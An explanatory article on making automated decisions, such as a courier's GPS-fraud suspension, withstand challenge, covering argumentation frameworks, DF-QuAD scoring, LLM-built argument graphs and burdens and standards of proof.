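# Designing AI decision procedures that withstand adversarial challenge

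## What it means for a decision to survive a challenge

Organisations use software to decide who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and which drivers may keep working for a ride-hailing app. Some people who lose out from these decisions dispute them. Others learn how the software works and change their behaviour to get the outcome they want. A decision procedure withstands adversarial challenge if whoever runs it can still defend an outcome when someone with opposing interests attacks it. Work on designing such procedures draws on law, philosophy, computer security and safety engineering.

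A *decision procedure* is the whole process that takes a case to an outcome: the rule, the inputs, the model, and any human steps and review. Because the procedure includes more than the model, a bank with an excellent model can still have a poor procedure if it feeds the model outdated records or nobody reads the appeals. A *challenge* is a reasoned attempt by an interested party to change a decision or overturn the procedure itself.

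### A courier and a GPS trace

In a hypothetical case, a delivery platform pays couriers by the order and offers each order to couriers whose phones report a position near the restaurant. Its terms forbid couriers to falsify their location, and the penalty is suspension. A model reads each phone's GPS trace (its series of timed positions) and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the courier is to have falsified it. If the score is above 0.8, the software suspends the account immediately. One evening a courier's trace jumps 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, a speed of 1,080 kilometres an hour, and then jumps back. The model returns 0.91. The courier receives a message that mentions only "suspected location fraud". She replies that she was riding through an underpass among tall buildings, and that she delivered the order.

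Uber's notice to drivers at Seattle–Tacoma airport lists GPS manipulation and switching off one's location among the forms of fraud for which drivers can lose their accounts. LAist reported that the company deactivated a couple of dozen drivers at Los Angeles airport over apps that sent fake positions and moved them to the front of the pick-up queue. But honest drivers' location data can look odd too. A personal blog post, *Who Knew GPS Spoofing was a Thing for Uber and Lyft?* (2025), lists tunnels, tall buildings and tree cover as ordinary causes of bad positions. It infers that platforms will occasionally remove honest drivers by mistake, but gives no figures on how often.

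### The four parts of a decision

The suspension depends on facts, a rule, an inference from the facts to the outcome, and the authority of whoever or whatever decides. An objector can challenge any one of these while accepting the rest.

| Part | In the courier's case | A challenge to it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Her phone reported a jump of 1.5 km in five seconds | The trace came from another courier's phone, because the platform had mixed up two accounts |
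| Rule | The platform suspends couriers who falsify their location | The terms in force that evening promised a warning before any suspension |
| Inference | A jump like this means that the courier falsified her location | An underpass among tall buildings produces the same jump |
| Authority | The software may suspend an account by itself | The law requires a human being to take part, and none did |

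The division resembles the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout of an argument, in which data support a claim, a warrant licenses the step from data to claim, and backing supports the warrant. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) applies that layout to the records of institutional decisions, with the evidence as the data, the rule as the warrant, and the authority as the source of the backing. For automated decisions, it helps to separate the inference from the rule, since much of the uncertainty is in the inference. Hardly anyone objects to a rule against faking one's location, for example, but the platform never observes the faking itself and has to guess from a trace whether it happened.

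Mistakes of fact can be mundane, and a sound model does not correct them. In ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder*, about a Chicago-area driver who wrongly lost account access, a representative of other drivers says that wrongful deactivations happen over all types of documents, most often insurance cards. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives an example from lending, where a bank may pull the court records of a different person with the same name.

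Freiesleben and colleagues describe two ways to attack the inference. The first is to point out that a developer could usually have trained many different models that perform equally well overall yet disagree about particular people. Suppose the platform trains ten such models on the same data, and six would suspend the courier while four would clear her. Whichever decision her data warrant, at least four of the ten models get her case wrong. More generally, the chance that a model from this training process errs about a person is at least the smaller of the two shares, here about 0.4. This bound assumes that the recorded facts are right, and it is no longer a strong objection if the platform has a good reason to prefer the model it chose. The second way is to bring in evidence that the model never considered. A timestamped photograph of the meal on the customer's doorstep does not show that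 the trace was recorded wrongly, but it may well change what one should conclude from the trace.

Challenges to authority, by contrast, can succeed even when the decision was correct. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that cooperated on the case, the Dutch authority objected to deactivations for suspected fraud and for low customer ratings because no human had intervened. Its objection did not depend on whether a given driver had cheated. Uber disputes the finding. In a report on Euronext, it said that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, and that it would appeal.

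All of these challenges require a record. As Brandes points out, people cannot contest a rule, an input or an authority that nobody wrote down.

### Who challenges, and with what access

The person affected wants one past outcome changed and usually knows little about how it came about. Devins Baker had given about 18,000 rides for Uber in eight years, with a rating of 4.96, when the company closed his account shortly before Christmas 2024. By his account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *New lawsuit alleges Uber is violating drivers' rights. Here's how* (2026), he received an automated message that accused him of reckless driving and gave no further details. A drivers' organisation has sued over what it calls the lack of a real appeals process. Uber calls the suit baseless and says it gives every deactivated driver a reason and that a real person evaluates each appeal.

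In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and sorted them by what the challengers had managed to learn about the system. Among resolved cases, challengers with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and challengers with none succeeded in 1 of 11. This is poor evidence that access causes success, because Stewart coded the cases alone, only 11 resolved cases involved no access, and by his own account the gap almost certainly reflects which disputes reach court and in what form. The figures do support the more modest claim that a person who cannot see the inputs or test the outputs has very little on which to base a challenge.

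A counterparty has a different aim, which is to steer the outcome, and a different kind of access: control over some of the input. The Los Angeles drivers with their fake positions are an obvious example. Control need not involve any false data, though. Researchers whose work the University of Warwick describes found Uber drivers organising mass "switch-offs", in which many drivers in one area went offline together so that the shortage would trigger higher fares. Every phone reported the truth. (Whether this counts as manipulation depends on which changes of fact the procedure allows to move its decisions, a matter that needs its own treatment.)

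An honest courier's complaint looks like a cheat's to the platform, because both say that the trace is misleading and both ask what the model looks for. Huang and Grote (2026) acknowledge in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the understanding that lets people contest a decision also lets them strategically adjust their attributes to get the outcome they want. Although a platform can use this risk as an excuse to tell nobody anything, a procedure that ignores it will help cheats.

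An auditor examines the procedure as a whole and asks whether anyone should be using it. Auditors may have expert staff and, where the law grants them, powers of investigation. Their conclusions do not always hold for single cases. Huang and Grote imagine a health model that is 95% accurate and a patient who has good reason to think he belongs to the other 5%; his complaint can be sound even if the model passes its audit. A procedure can also treat a group unjustly without harming every member of it. People affected by single decisions can themselves prompt an audit. The Uber case began in 2020 with a collective complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and it took six years to produce the fine for automated decisions.

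### Defensible, as distinct from four other things

A decision is *defensible* if the decider can answer every challenge of a stated kind to a stated standard. A defensible decision is easy to mistake for one that is correct, persuasive, unchallenged or robust to small changes in input.

On correctness, Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions. The first matches the truth, so the platform suspends the courier if and only if she falsified her location. The second is the decision the evidence warrants, which is to suspend her if the true probability of falsification, given the features on record, exceeds the platform's chosen threshold, here 0.8. The third is the actual decision, which uses the model's estimate of that probability and the data as stored, either of which may be wrong. If the courier really did fake her position, but the platform suspended her because of a stranger's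 trace, the outcome is correct but the platform cannot defend it. Conversely, a bank might refuse an applicant because all the observable evidence is against her, only for her to win the lottery later, so that she would have repaid. The bank was wrong about her but could still defend the refusal. As Brandes notes, European law similarly separates whether a decision was right from whether it was adequately justified. The Court of Justice treats inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, distinct from the question of whether the decision was lawful in substance.

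It is easier to make a decision persuasive than to make it survive a challenge. Huang and Grote describe Kenji, a job applicant rejected by a model that would have hired him if he had had one more year of experience, and would also have hired him if he had been white. An employer who tells Kenji only about the missing year has given him a true and quite convincing account, but has withheld the fact that would overturn the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this is normal when the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposing interests, because the giver can usually choose among many explanations and will pick one that suits her.

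The absence of a challenge is even weaker evidence that a decision was right. The Star (2025) reports on a University of Washington study of drivers in Seattle who had lost access to their accounts. Over 19 months, 1,420 sought help, and about 80% of them eventually got their accounts back, after a median wait of 11 weeks. Each deactivation stood unchallenged until the driver sought help. The 80% figure does not carry over to drivers who never complained, since people with a good case are probably more likely to seek help, and a platform may reinstate someone for reasons other than having been wrong. But the mistakes were probably not limited to the people who complained. Stewart lists five barriers that can each block a challenge: the person gets no reason; she gets a reason that she cannot check; she has evidence but nowhere to take it; the forum has no standards; or a successful challenge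 changes nothing. If a courier meets any of these barriers and takes a job elsewhere, the decision against her will look sound even if it was wrong.

The confusion between surviving a challenge and being robust comes mostly from machine learning, where researchers often worry, with reason, about outputs that flip when the input changes slightly. Some decisions should flip. A lender that refuses a 17-year-old and accepts an otherwise nearly identical 18-year-old is acting on a difference in legal capacity, and Freiesleben and colleagues use this example to show that such jumps can be justified. Stable decisions can also be wrong. Software that suspended every courier, whatever the trace, would be completely robust. Even when two similar people clearly deserve the same treatment, a difference between their decisions shows only that one of them is wrong, and that may not be the decision being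 challenged.

### Proof against what?

Under this definition, calling a procedure "adversarial-proof" makes sense only with a stated class of challenges, a standard for answering them, and a set of assumptions.

The class matters because new evidence can undo a decision that was right on the old evidence. The trace alone may warrant suspending the courier, but it may no longer do so once the doorstep photograph is considered. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore define an unwarranted decision relative to a fixed set of features. They also measure it against the decider's own norms, so their definition does not cover objections to the norms themselves. A courier who thinks that 0.8 is far too low a bar for taking away somebody's income is making a legitimate challenge that better modelling cannot answer.

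Huang and Grote distinguish information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. The courier's remark about the underpass, with a map attached, might easily be enough to trigger a review but not to overturn the decision. A platform that says its suspensions "hold up" should say which standard it means.

Such claims tend to be weakest in their assumptions. Suppose the platform checks every phone for fake-GPS apps and finds none on the courier's. This counts against cheating only if the phone was receiving genuine satellite signals, and the blog post on GPS spoofing mentions transmitters that send out false ones. A phone near such a transmitter would pass the check and report a false position. Automatic checks on decision records have the same weakness. Brandes tested them and concluded that a false record passes every one, because they compare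 fields with one another rather than with the world.

The platform might be able to defend the claim that its suspension survives any challenge to the facts or the inference from a courier who cannot alter the restaurant's or the customer's records. The suspension survives if a reviewer finds falsification more likely than not. The claim assumes that the stored trace is the one the courier's phone sent and that the signals were genuine. It is much narrower than "adversarial-proof", and an opponent can test each part of it. A decision-maker could still cheat by listing only the challenges it already knows how to answer. The list has to be based on what couriers, fraudsters and regulators can do, which a platform has an interest in underestimating.

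Methods for meeting such challenges come mainly from three traditions. In adversarial legal procedure, opposing parties present evidence and arguments to a neutral decision-maker. In red-teaming, people or models look for inputs or arguments that make a procedure fail. In argument-based assurance, a developer presents a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. This argument concerns the system, whereas a court case concerns a particular event.

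## Arguments, counter-arguments and what makes a decision stand

When the courier replies that she was riding through an underpass, the platform can answer her, and she can answer back. A reviewer reading the whole exchange needs a way to tell which arguments still stand at the end. Formal argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence, offers exact rules for this. It represents a dispute as a graph, with a node for each argument and an arrow for each attack, and uses the arrows to compute which arguments a reasonable person could accept together.

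### Which arguments stand

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave the formal account of argument on which most later work builds. He wanted to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. His *argumentation framework* consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. It leaves out everything else about the arguments, including how convincing they are.

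A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks itself or another member. An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set if the set attacks all of the argument's attackers. An argument with no attackers is therefore acceptable with respect to any set, even the empty set. A conflict-free set is *admissible* if each of its members is acceptable with respect to it, which means that the set itself attacks every argument that attacks one of its members.

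Dung then defines several kinds of *extension*, a set of arguments that one could accept together. To find the *grounded extension* of a finite framework, one starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds every argument that is acceptable with respect to the current set, stopping when a round adds nothing. If F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S, the grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

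These definitions can give different answers. In a well-known example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a Quaker and therefore a pacifist, and the other is that he was a Republican and therefore not a pacifist. Each attacks the other. The grounded extension is empty because the procedure starts from unattacked arguments, and here there are none. Each argument alone forms a preferred extension, and both of these extensions are stable. A framework whose only argument attacks itself has no stable extension.

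The grounded extension is the most cautious basis for a decision that takes away someone's income. A platform that relied on preferred extensions could suspend the courier because one coherent set of arguments implies that she cheated, even if an equally coherent set implies that she didn't.

### Undermining, undercutting and rebutting

Dung's arrows show that one argument attacks another, but not how. Structured argumentation divides each argument into premises, an inference and a conclusion, and an attack can target any of them.

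The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to defeat a reason. If a wall looks red, one may infer that it is red. A reliable witness who reports that the wall is white supplies a *rebutting* defeater, which supports the opposite conclusion. The news that a red lamp is shining on the wall is an *undercutting* defeater. It gives no reason to think that the wall is some other colour, but the wall's red look no longer shows that it is red. Later frameworks, notably Henry Prakken's, also include *undermining*, which denies a premise. A *defeater*, in general, is a consideration that removes the support for a claim in one of these ways, if it stands. (Safety engineers look for defeaters in assurance cases too.)

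The courier can undermine the platform's argument by saying that the trace came from somebody else's phone. She can undercut it by saying that underpasses produce such jumps. Or she can rebut it by arguing that she did not falsify her location, since the platform's own check found no fake-GPS app on her phone.

The choice between rebutting a conclusion and undercutting the inference behind it matters because opposing arguments usually rebut each other. If a courier's evidence of honesty counts against the platform's conclusion that she committed fraud, the platform's evidence of fraud also counts against her claim to be honest, and somebody has to compare the two. In Prakken's framework, a rebuttal fails if its target is the stronger argument, but an undercutter, which attacks the inference, doesn't need that comparison. A courier who cannot prove her honesty is therefore better off attacking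 the platform's inference.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes no separate way to challenge the inference behind a decision. In its example, a lender refuses an applicant a youth loan because she is over 18. She can dispute her recorded age, or she can argue that she qualifies because she is under 25 and unemployed. The second argument succeeds if an explicit exception makes it stronger than the lender's.

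### The courier's case, move by move

Suppose the dispute runs to four arguments, and that an underpass counts as a tunnel.

- **A** (platform): The trace jumped 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so the courier falsified her location.
- **B** (courier): I was in a tunnel, where traces are unreliable, so the jump does not show that I falsified anything.
- **C** (platform): Our map has no tunnel on that route, so you were not in one.
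- **D** (courier): Your map is out of date, so it does not show whether there is a tunnel now.

B undercuts A, C undermines B, and D undercuts C. A reviewer can recompute the grounded extension after each move.

| Latest move | Rounds, starting from the empty set | Grounded extension | The suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | {A} | stands |
| B attacks A | {B} | {B} | falls |
| C attacks B | {C}, then {A, C} | {A, C} | stands |
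| D attacks C | {D}, then {B, D} | {B, D} | falls |

After the third move, C is the only argument without an attacker, so it enters the grounded extension in the first round. A enters in the second because C attacks B, A's only attacker. When D is added, C drops out and A loses its defender. Each reply has reversed the outcome, although the trace has not changed. Because the attacks form a chain with no loops, the grounded extension is also the only preferred and the only stable one, so the reviewer does not need to choose between definitions.

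The last row removes the platform's reason for suspending the courier, but it does not establish that she is honest. To go further, she needs her rebuttal, E: the check found no fake-GPS app, so she did not falsify her location. If A and E were the only arguments, they would attack each other, as in the Nixon example, and the grounded extension would be empty. Which side loses such a tie depends on the burden of proof. With all five arguments, the rounds give {D}, then {B, D}, then {B, D, E}. Her point about the tunnel defeats A, and E is then accepted because A was its only attacker.

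### The same dispute as a game

Playing the dispute as a game gives the same results. The platform is the *proponent* and opens with A. The courier is the *opponent*. They take turns, and each must attack the argument the other has just made. The platform may not repeat an argument within a line of play, and a player who has no move loses that line. If the courier loses a line, she may go back and try a different attack. The platform therefore has to answer every attack to win, and it can be sure of doing so exactly when A belongs to the grounded extension.

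In the courier's case the line runs A, B, C, D, and the platform has no reply. If the courier's only argument were E, she would still win, because the platform could answer E only with A, which it has already used. The ban on repetition stops the platform from holding its position by restating it.

Dignum and colleagues propose handling real complaints in much the same way, as a dialogue between the affected person and a representative of the institution. The representative may open by asserting, without giving a reason, that the loan should be rejected. The applicant can dispute this by asserting the contrary, which amounts to asking why and forces the representative to give a reason. Eventually the arguments rest on the software's input, such as the date of birth on an identity card. Arguments based on this input are the strongest in the scheme, though an applicant can still dispute them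 if the record contains an error. Whoever runs out of sufficiently strong arguments loses.

In their proposal, the institution lists in advance the kinds of argument and evidence that it will hear. That list has a large effect on who wins. If the platform does not accept arguments about the quality of its maps, the courier never gets to play D, and the suspension stands. As Dignum and colleagues acknowledge, people may need to contest the list as well. (In AI debate, two systems also take turns to argue opposite sides, but a judge decides between them and no graph settles the matter.)

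### Arguments with strengths

In Dung's framework, an attack either succeeds or fails, so D defeats C whether the evidence about the map is excellent or thin. *Quantitative bipolar* argumentation gives each argument a *base score* between 0 and 1 for its strength on its own, and allows arguments to support as well as attack one another. A fixed formula then calculates each argument's final strength from its base score, its attackers and its supporters.

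Antonio Rago and colleagues published one common formula, DF-QuAD, in 2016. It first combines the attackers of a claim into a single number, *a*. For attackers with strengths v₁ to vₙ,

a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

and it combines the supporters into *s* in the same way. With no attackers, *a* is 0. For a claim with base score *b*, the final strength is

b − b(a − s) if a ≥ s, and b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s > a.

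A claim with a base score of 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.8 has a strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. Adding a supporter of strength 0.9, which outweighs the attacker by 0.1, raises the claim's strength to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. A second attacker of strength 0.5 would bring the combined attack to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, equal to the support, and the claim's strength would return to 0.5.

The formula treats every argument as a separate consideration, even if one merely rewords another. Ten attackers of strength 0.2 have a combined strength of about 0.89. Someone free to add arguments could therefore outweigh a sound claim with many weak attacks, unless a person or another program removes duplicates first.

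For the courier, suppose that the platform adopts DF-QuAD, uses the model's score of 0.91 as the base score of A, and suspends only if A ends above 0.8. Let B have a base score of 0.8 and C one of 0.9. Before D appears, C cuts B from 0.8 to 0.08, which leaves A at about 0.84, and the courier stays suspended. If D has strength 0.6, C falls to 0.36, B recovers to about 0.51, and A drops to about 0.44. (That figure is not a 44% probability that she cheated. It measures how well the platform's argument has survived the others, given the scores.)

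### Finding the change that would reverse the outcome

Since the formula is fixed and every number in it is visible, a challenger can also work backwards from the outcome she wants. In the courier's case, A falls to the 0.8 threshold once D reaches a strength of about 0.06. Even a slight doubt about the map is enough, so the courier knows to focus on challenging the map, and the platform knows the courier's suspension depends on how recent the map is.

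In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) solve a general version of this problem. They give every arrow a weight between 0 and 1 for how relevant one argument is to another, and multiply the strength of each attacker or supporter by that weight. Their *contestability problem* is to find weights that give a chosen argument a desired strength.

In the small example above, with both weights at 1, the claim has strength 0.55. If the challenger lowers the supporter's weight slightly, the claim's strength falls by 0.45 times that amount. To bring the claim down to 0.5, she has to cut the supporter's weight to about 0.89. She can also see that no choice of weights takes the claim below 0.10 or above 0.95. Yin and colleagues prove that, under the formulas they study, such a range exists for any graph without loops, and each value within it results from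 some choice of weights.

For larger graphs, they use a search. The program changes one weight slightly, recomputes the strength of the claim, and records the change. After doing this for every weight, it adjusts them all to bring the strength closer to the target, then repeats. The researchers generated 100 random loop-free graphs at each size from 10 to 100 arguments and set the target at the midpoint of the attainable range. The search hit the target every time, though it occasionally needed up to four attempts, and the average run took less than 1.5 seconds. The graphs were artificial and the targets attainable by design, so the test shows that the search works but not that people can make good use of it. The search also doesn't distinguish justified changes of weight from convenient ones, so a fraudster can use it as easily as an honest courier.

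### Letting a language model write the arguments

For a long time, experts wrote the arguments and set their base scores by hand. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) use a language model instead. The model writes a short argument for a claim and another against it, then rates how compelling each argument is, from 0% to 100%, in response to separate prompts. DF-QuAD uses these ratings to calculate the claim's final strength, and the system labels the claim true if that strength is above 0.5. In a deeper version, the model also writes a supporting and an attacking argument for each of the first two, which makes seven arguments including the claim.

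The researchers tested this on 500 true-or-false claims from each of three collections. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exam questions. They compared the method with asking the model directly, asking it for a confidence score, and asking it to reason step by step before answering. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind current ones. The table gives accuracy for some of them. In the "estimated start" column, the model also sets the claim's base score. In the "neutral start" column, the claim starts at 0.5, so only the arguments determine the result.

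| Claims and model | Asked directly | Step by step | Arguments, estimated start | Arguments, neutral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, Mixtral | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| MedClaim, GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

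Freedman and colleagues conclude that the argumentative method performs comparably with step-by-step reasoning. That slightly overstates its performance on the medical claims, where even its best version trailed the best alternative for seven of the eight models. The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants to defend the outputs. GPT-4o got 85% of the medical claims right when asked directly but only 74% when the decision had to rest on its written arguments. The estimated start recovers most of the gap by including the model's overall confidence in the claim, a number with no supporting reasons in the graph.

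In return, the method offers a guarantee about corrections. An argument is *pro* if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and *con* if the number is odd, so an attacker of an attacker counts as pro. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's score, and raising the base score of a con argument never raises it. The same holds for adding pro or con arguments. In one StrategyClaim example, the system wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who spots the fallacy in that argument can lower its score to 0.5, which changes the label to true. A user who disputes an ordinary chatbot's answer has no assurance that a good objection will move it in the right direction, or at all.

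The guarantee covers only the direction of any change. A correction can leave the outcome unchanged, and the formula responds to a mistaken correction in the same way as to a sound one.

### Correcting a case and correcting the rule

A user who lowers that score corrects only one answer, and someone has to catch the same fallacy again if it appears in another case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls this *local* contestability. A method is *globally* contestable if a challenge to one case can also improve how the mechanism handles other cases. For the courier, a local correction would discount C in her dispute. A global correction would change the platform's general argument so that it relies on a map only if the map is newer than the latest roadworks, and the next courier through the underpass would not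 be suspended.

ArgEval generates its arguments before it receives any case. A language model reads policy documents, lists the available options, and builds a general graph of arguments for and against each one, including the conditions under which each argument applies. When a case arrives, the model extracts the relevant facts, a program removes the arguments whose conditions the facts do not meet, and DF-QuAD scores the remaining arguments.

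Dejl and colleagues tested the system on treatment for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Four clinical guidelines served as the policy documents, and the system chose among nine treatments. The researchers created 360 artificial patients by combining four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of general fitness, three tumour locations and two sexes, and had a model write a short description of each. Rules informed and reviewed by an oncologist classed each treatment as recommended, perhaps recommended or not recommended. The score below is the share of the system's recommendations that matched these classes. The bands of strength overlap, so a strength of 0.6 counts as correct for both "recommended" and "perhaps recommended".

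| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Fresh arguments for each patient, best version | 0.868 | 0.862 |
| ArgEval, best of eight versions | 0.849 | 0.882 |
| ArgEval, worst of eight versions | 0.443 | 0.628 |

At its best, ArgEval is competitive with the alternatives, but its results depend heavily on the settings. Dejl and colleagues attribute this dependence to its design, in which any flaw in a general graph affects every patient.

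The same property allows corrections based on one patient to improve results for others. The researchers took a middling version, which scored 0.801 with gpt-oss-20b, and examined its advice for a single patient. It had ranked surgery and a strong course of radiotherapy too highly, though both were unsuitable. For the radiotherapy, the researchers slightly adjusted the base scores. The graph already contained the right reasons against surgery, but the model had not recognised that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, so the researchers clarified the descriptions of two facts it had to extract. The score on all 360 patients rose to 0.878.

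This is a good demonstration that one challenge can repair a rule, but the size of the gain is partly due to the test. The thalamus was one of only three tumour locations, so 120 of the 360 patients shared it, and a real hospital's errors would probably be more varied. In addition, the system's own designers made the corrections. A misguided correction would spread just as widely, which is a reason to check global changes against other cases before they take effect.

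### Whether such systems make decisions defensible

Membership in the grounded extension means that every attack in the graph has an answer. This resembles an exact version of defensibility, but it covers only the arguments that somebody has put into the graph. In the courier's case, if the platform had closed the complaint just after it put forward C, when it was ahead, its records would have shown a suspension that survived every objection. Under Dung's rules, whoever argues last wins, so a deadline for replies can matter as much as the evidence.

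Leofante, Ayoobi, Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, would reply that an argument graph should not stay fixed. They think a contestable system has to explain itself, take in the challenger's grounds, interact with her over several rounds, and change when she is right. They give the example of a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment, so that any career break counts against an applicant. Someone who took parental leave can contest the refusal or the reasoning behind it, and a regulator can contest the rule for everyone. Redress may mean adding an exception to the rule. Argumentation researchers have developed methods for revising graphs in this way.

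They also point to *incomplete* frameworks, which can mark an argument or an attack as uncertain. If the platform marks D as uncertain, the suspension stands in one version of the graph and falls in the other, so the platform should find out how old the map is before it suspends anyone. This works only because somebody has already thought of D. No calculation on a graph will reveal an argument that is missing from it, and a language model that writes one argument for each side may well miss D.

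The base scores are another weakness because they come from a fallible model. Freedman and colleagues describe their explanations as faithful, and they are in the sense that the verdict follows from the arguments and scores by a formula that anyone can check. But the explanations do not show why the model gave a fallacious argument a score of 0.9. For such errors, Leofante and colleagues rely on redress, in which a challenger points out the error and the system corrects it, if necessary by retraining. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, add that each argument should point to the passage it came from, so that a reader can check whether the source supports it.

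Both remedies assume that people will do the checking. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting a machine's arguments might take longer than doing the work without it, and warn that users may trust the arguments too much. They also worry about arguments that have the right style but break the rules of the field, which are the hardest for a layperson to catch. Neither Freedman and colleagues nor Dejl and colleagues had tested their systems on the people who would use them, and both left that to future work. The evidence that a challenger could find the faulty score therefore consists mostly of examples the researchers picked and corrected themselves.

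Finally, some of the calculations take a lot of computing time. The grounded extension is quick to compute. Deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on the worst graphs. Graded strengths are quick to compute if the graph has no loops, but with loops, as Yin and colleagues note, the numbers sometimes fail to settle. Leofante and colleagues concede that modern AI systems will need large-scale solvers that nobody has yet built, and considerable engineering to join the parts.

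Argumentative language models and ArgEval avoid the problem by allowing only trees, in which every argument bears on the claim by a single path. But a tree cannot represent two arguments that attack each other, as A and E do, so the designer has to put one side's claim at the root and require the other side to refute it. In Freedman and colleagues' system, a claim that ends at exactly 0.5 counts as false. When the arguments balance, the courier therefore keeps her account if the root claim is "the courier falsified her location" but loses it if the root claim is "the courier was honest".

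## Who must prove what, and how strongly

Some disputes end with both sides equally well supported, and in others neither side has any evidence, but the platform must still either suspend a courier's account or leave it open. That outcome should not depend on how a programmer happened to phrase the claim at the root of a tree. The platform therefore needs a *burden of proof*, a rule chosen in advance and for a reason that determines who loses when nobody establishes the point. It also needs a *standard of proof*, which sets how strongly a party must support a point before it counts as established.

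### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties, as Gordon, Prakken and Walton explain in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (2007). A party with the *burden of production* must bring some evidence on a point or lose that point at once. A party with the *burden of persuasion* loses if the decision-maker is still unconvinced after hearing everything. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore held that the burden of persuasion never shifts, but the burden of production can pass from one side to the other.

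In the courier's case, the platform produces the trace. The courier then has to produce evidence about the underpass, perhaps a map, and the platform has to respond to it. If the platform has the burden of persuasion, it loses if the reviewer still cannot tell whether she cheated. The burden of producing evidence on a point and the burden of persuasion can fall on different parties. In a criminal trial, a defendant who claims self-defence has to produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution then has to persuade the court that he was not defending himself.

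A *presumption* requires the decision-maker to treat a point as true until someone proves otherwise. The presumption of innocence, for example, means the prosecution must prove guilt. Gordon and colleagues note that questioning a legal presumption does not remove it, because the party who wants to rebut it must prove otherwise. If a platform presumes that its stored traces are accurate, the courier has to prove a fault in a database that she cannot see.

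### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose the reviewer has considered all the evidence and puts the probability that the courier cheated at *p*. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrongful sanction (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed one (a false negative). Suspending her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving her alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Suspension is the cheaper choice when

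(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed cheat, the threshold is 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of attempts to analyse legal proof with probability theory, gives the same derivation and the numbers that supporters of this approach usually attach to American courts' standards of proof. The last column below follows from the formula.

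| Legal standard | Typical use | Probability needed | Cost of a wrongful sanction relative to a missed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | above 0.5 | 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Weighty civil cases, such as committing someone to hospital | about 0.75 to 0.8 | 3 to 4 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal cases | above 0.95, say | 19 |

Courts do not decide by these numbers, and some judges have warned against defining reasonable doubt at all. An automated procedure, though, needs someone to choose a number. If the platform's model's probabilities are accurate, its cut-off of 0.8 implies that a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed cheat. A courier who thinks 0.8 is too low can then argue specifically that losing her income is more than four times as bad. The platform also has a motive to set the ratio too low, since it loses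 money when it misses fraud, while the courier loses income when she is wrongly suspended.

The formula leaves out the benefits of correct decisions, but one can include them by measuring each cost as the difference between the wrong decision and the right one for that kind of courier. With a threshold of 0.9, at most 10% of suspensions should be mistaken if the probabilities are accurate. The threshold does not fix the ratio of wrongful suspensions to missed cheats, which depends on how many couriers fall at each level of probability.

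### What a flag is worth

When few couriers cheat, the probability that a flagged courier cheated can be far lower than the detector's accuracy. Suppose that the platform's detector flags 95% of couriers who falsify their location (its *sensitivity*) and clears 95% of those who don't (its *specificity*), and that 1% of couriers cheat. Of 10,000 couriers, 100 cheat, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The chance that a flagged courier cheated is therefore 95 / (95 + 495), or about 16%.

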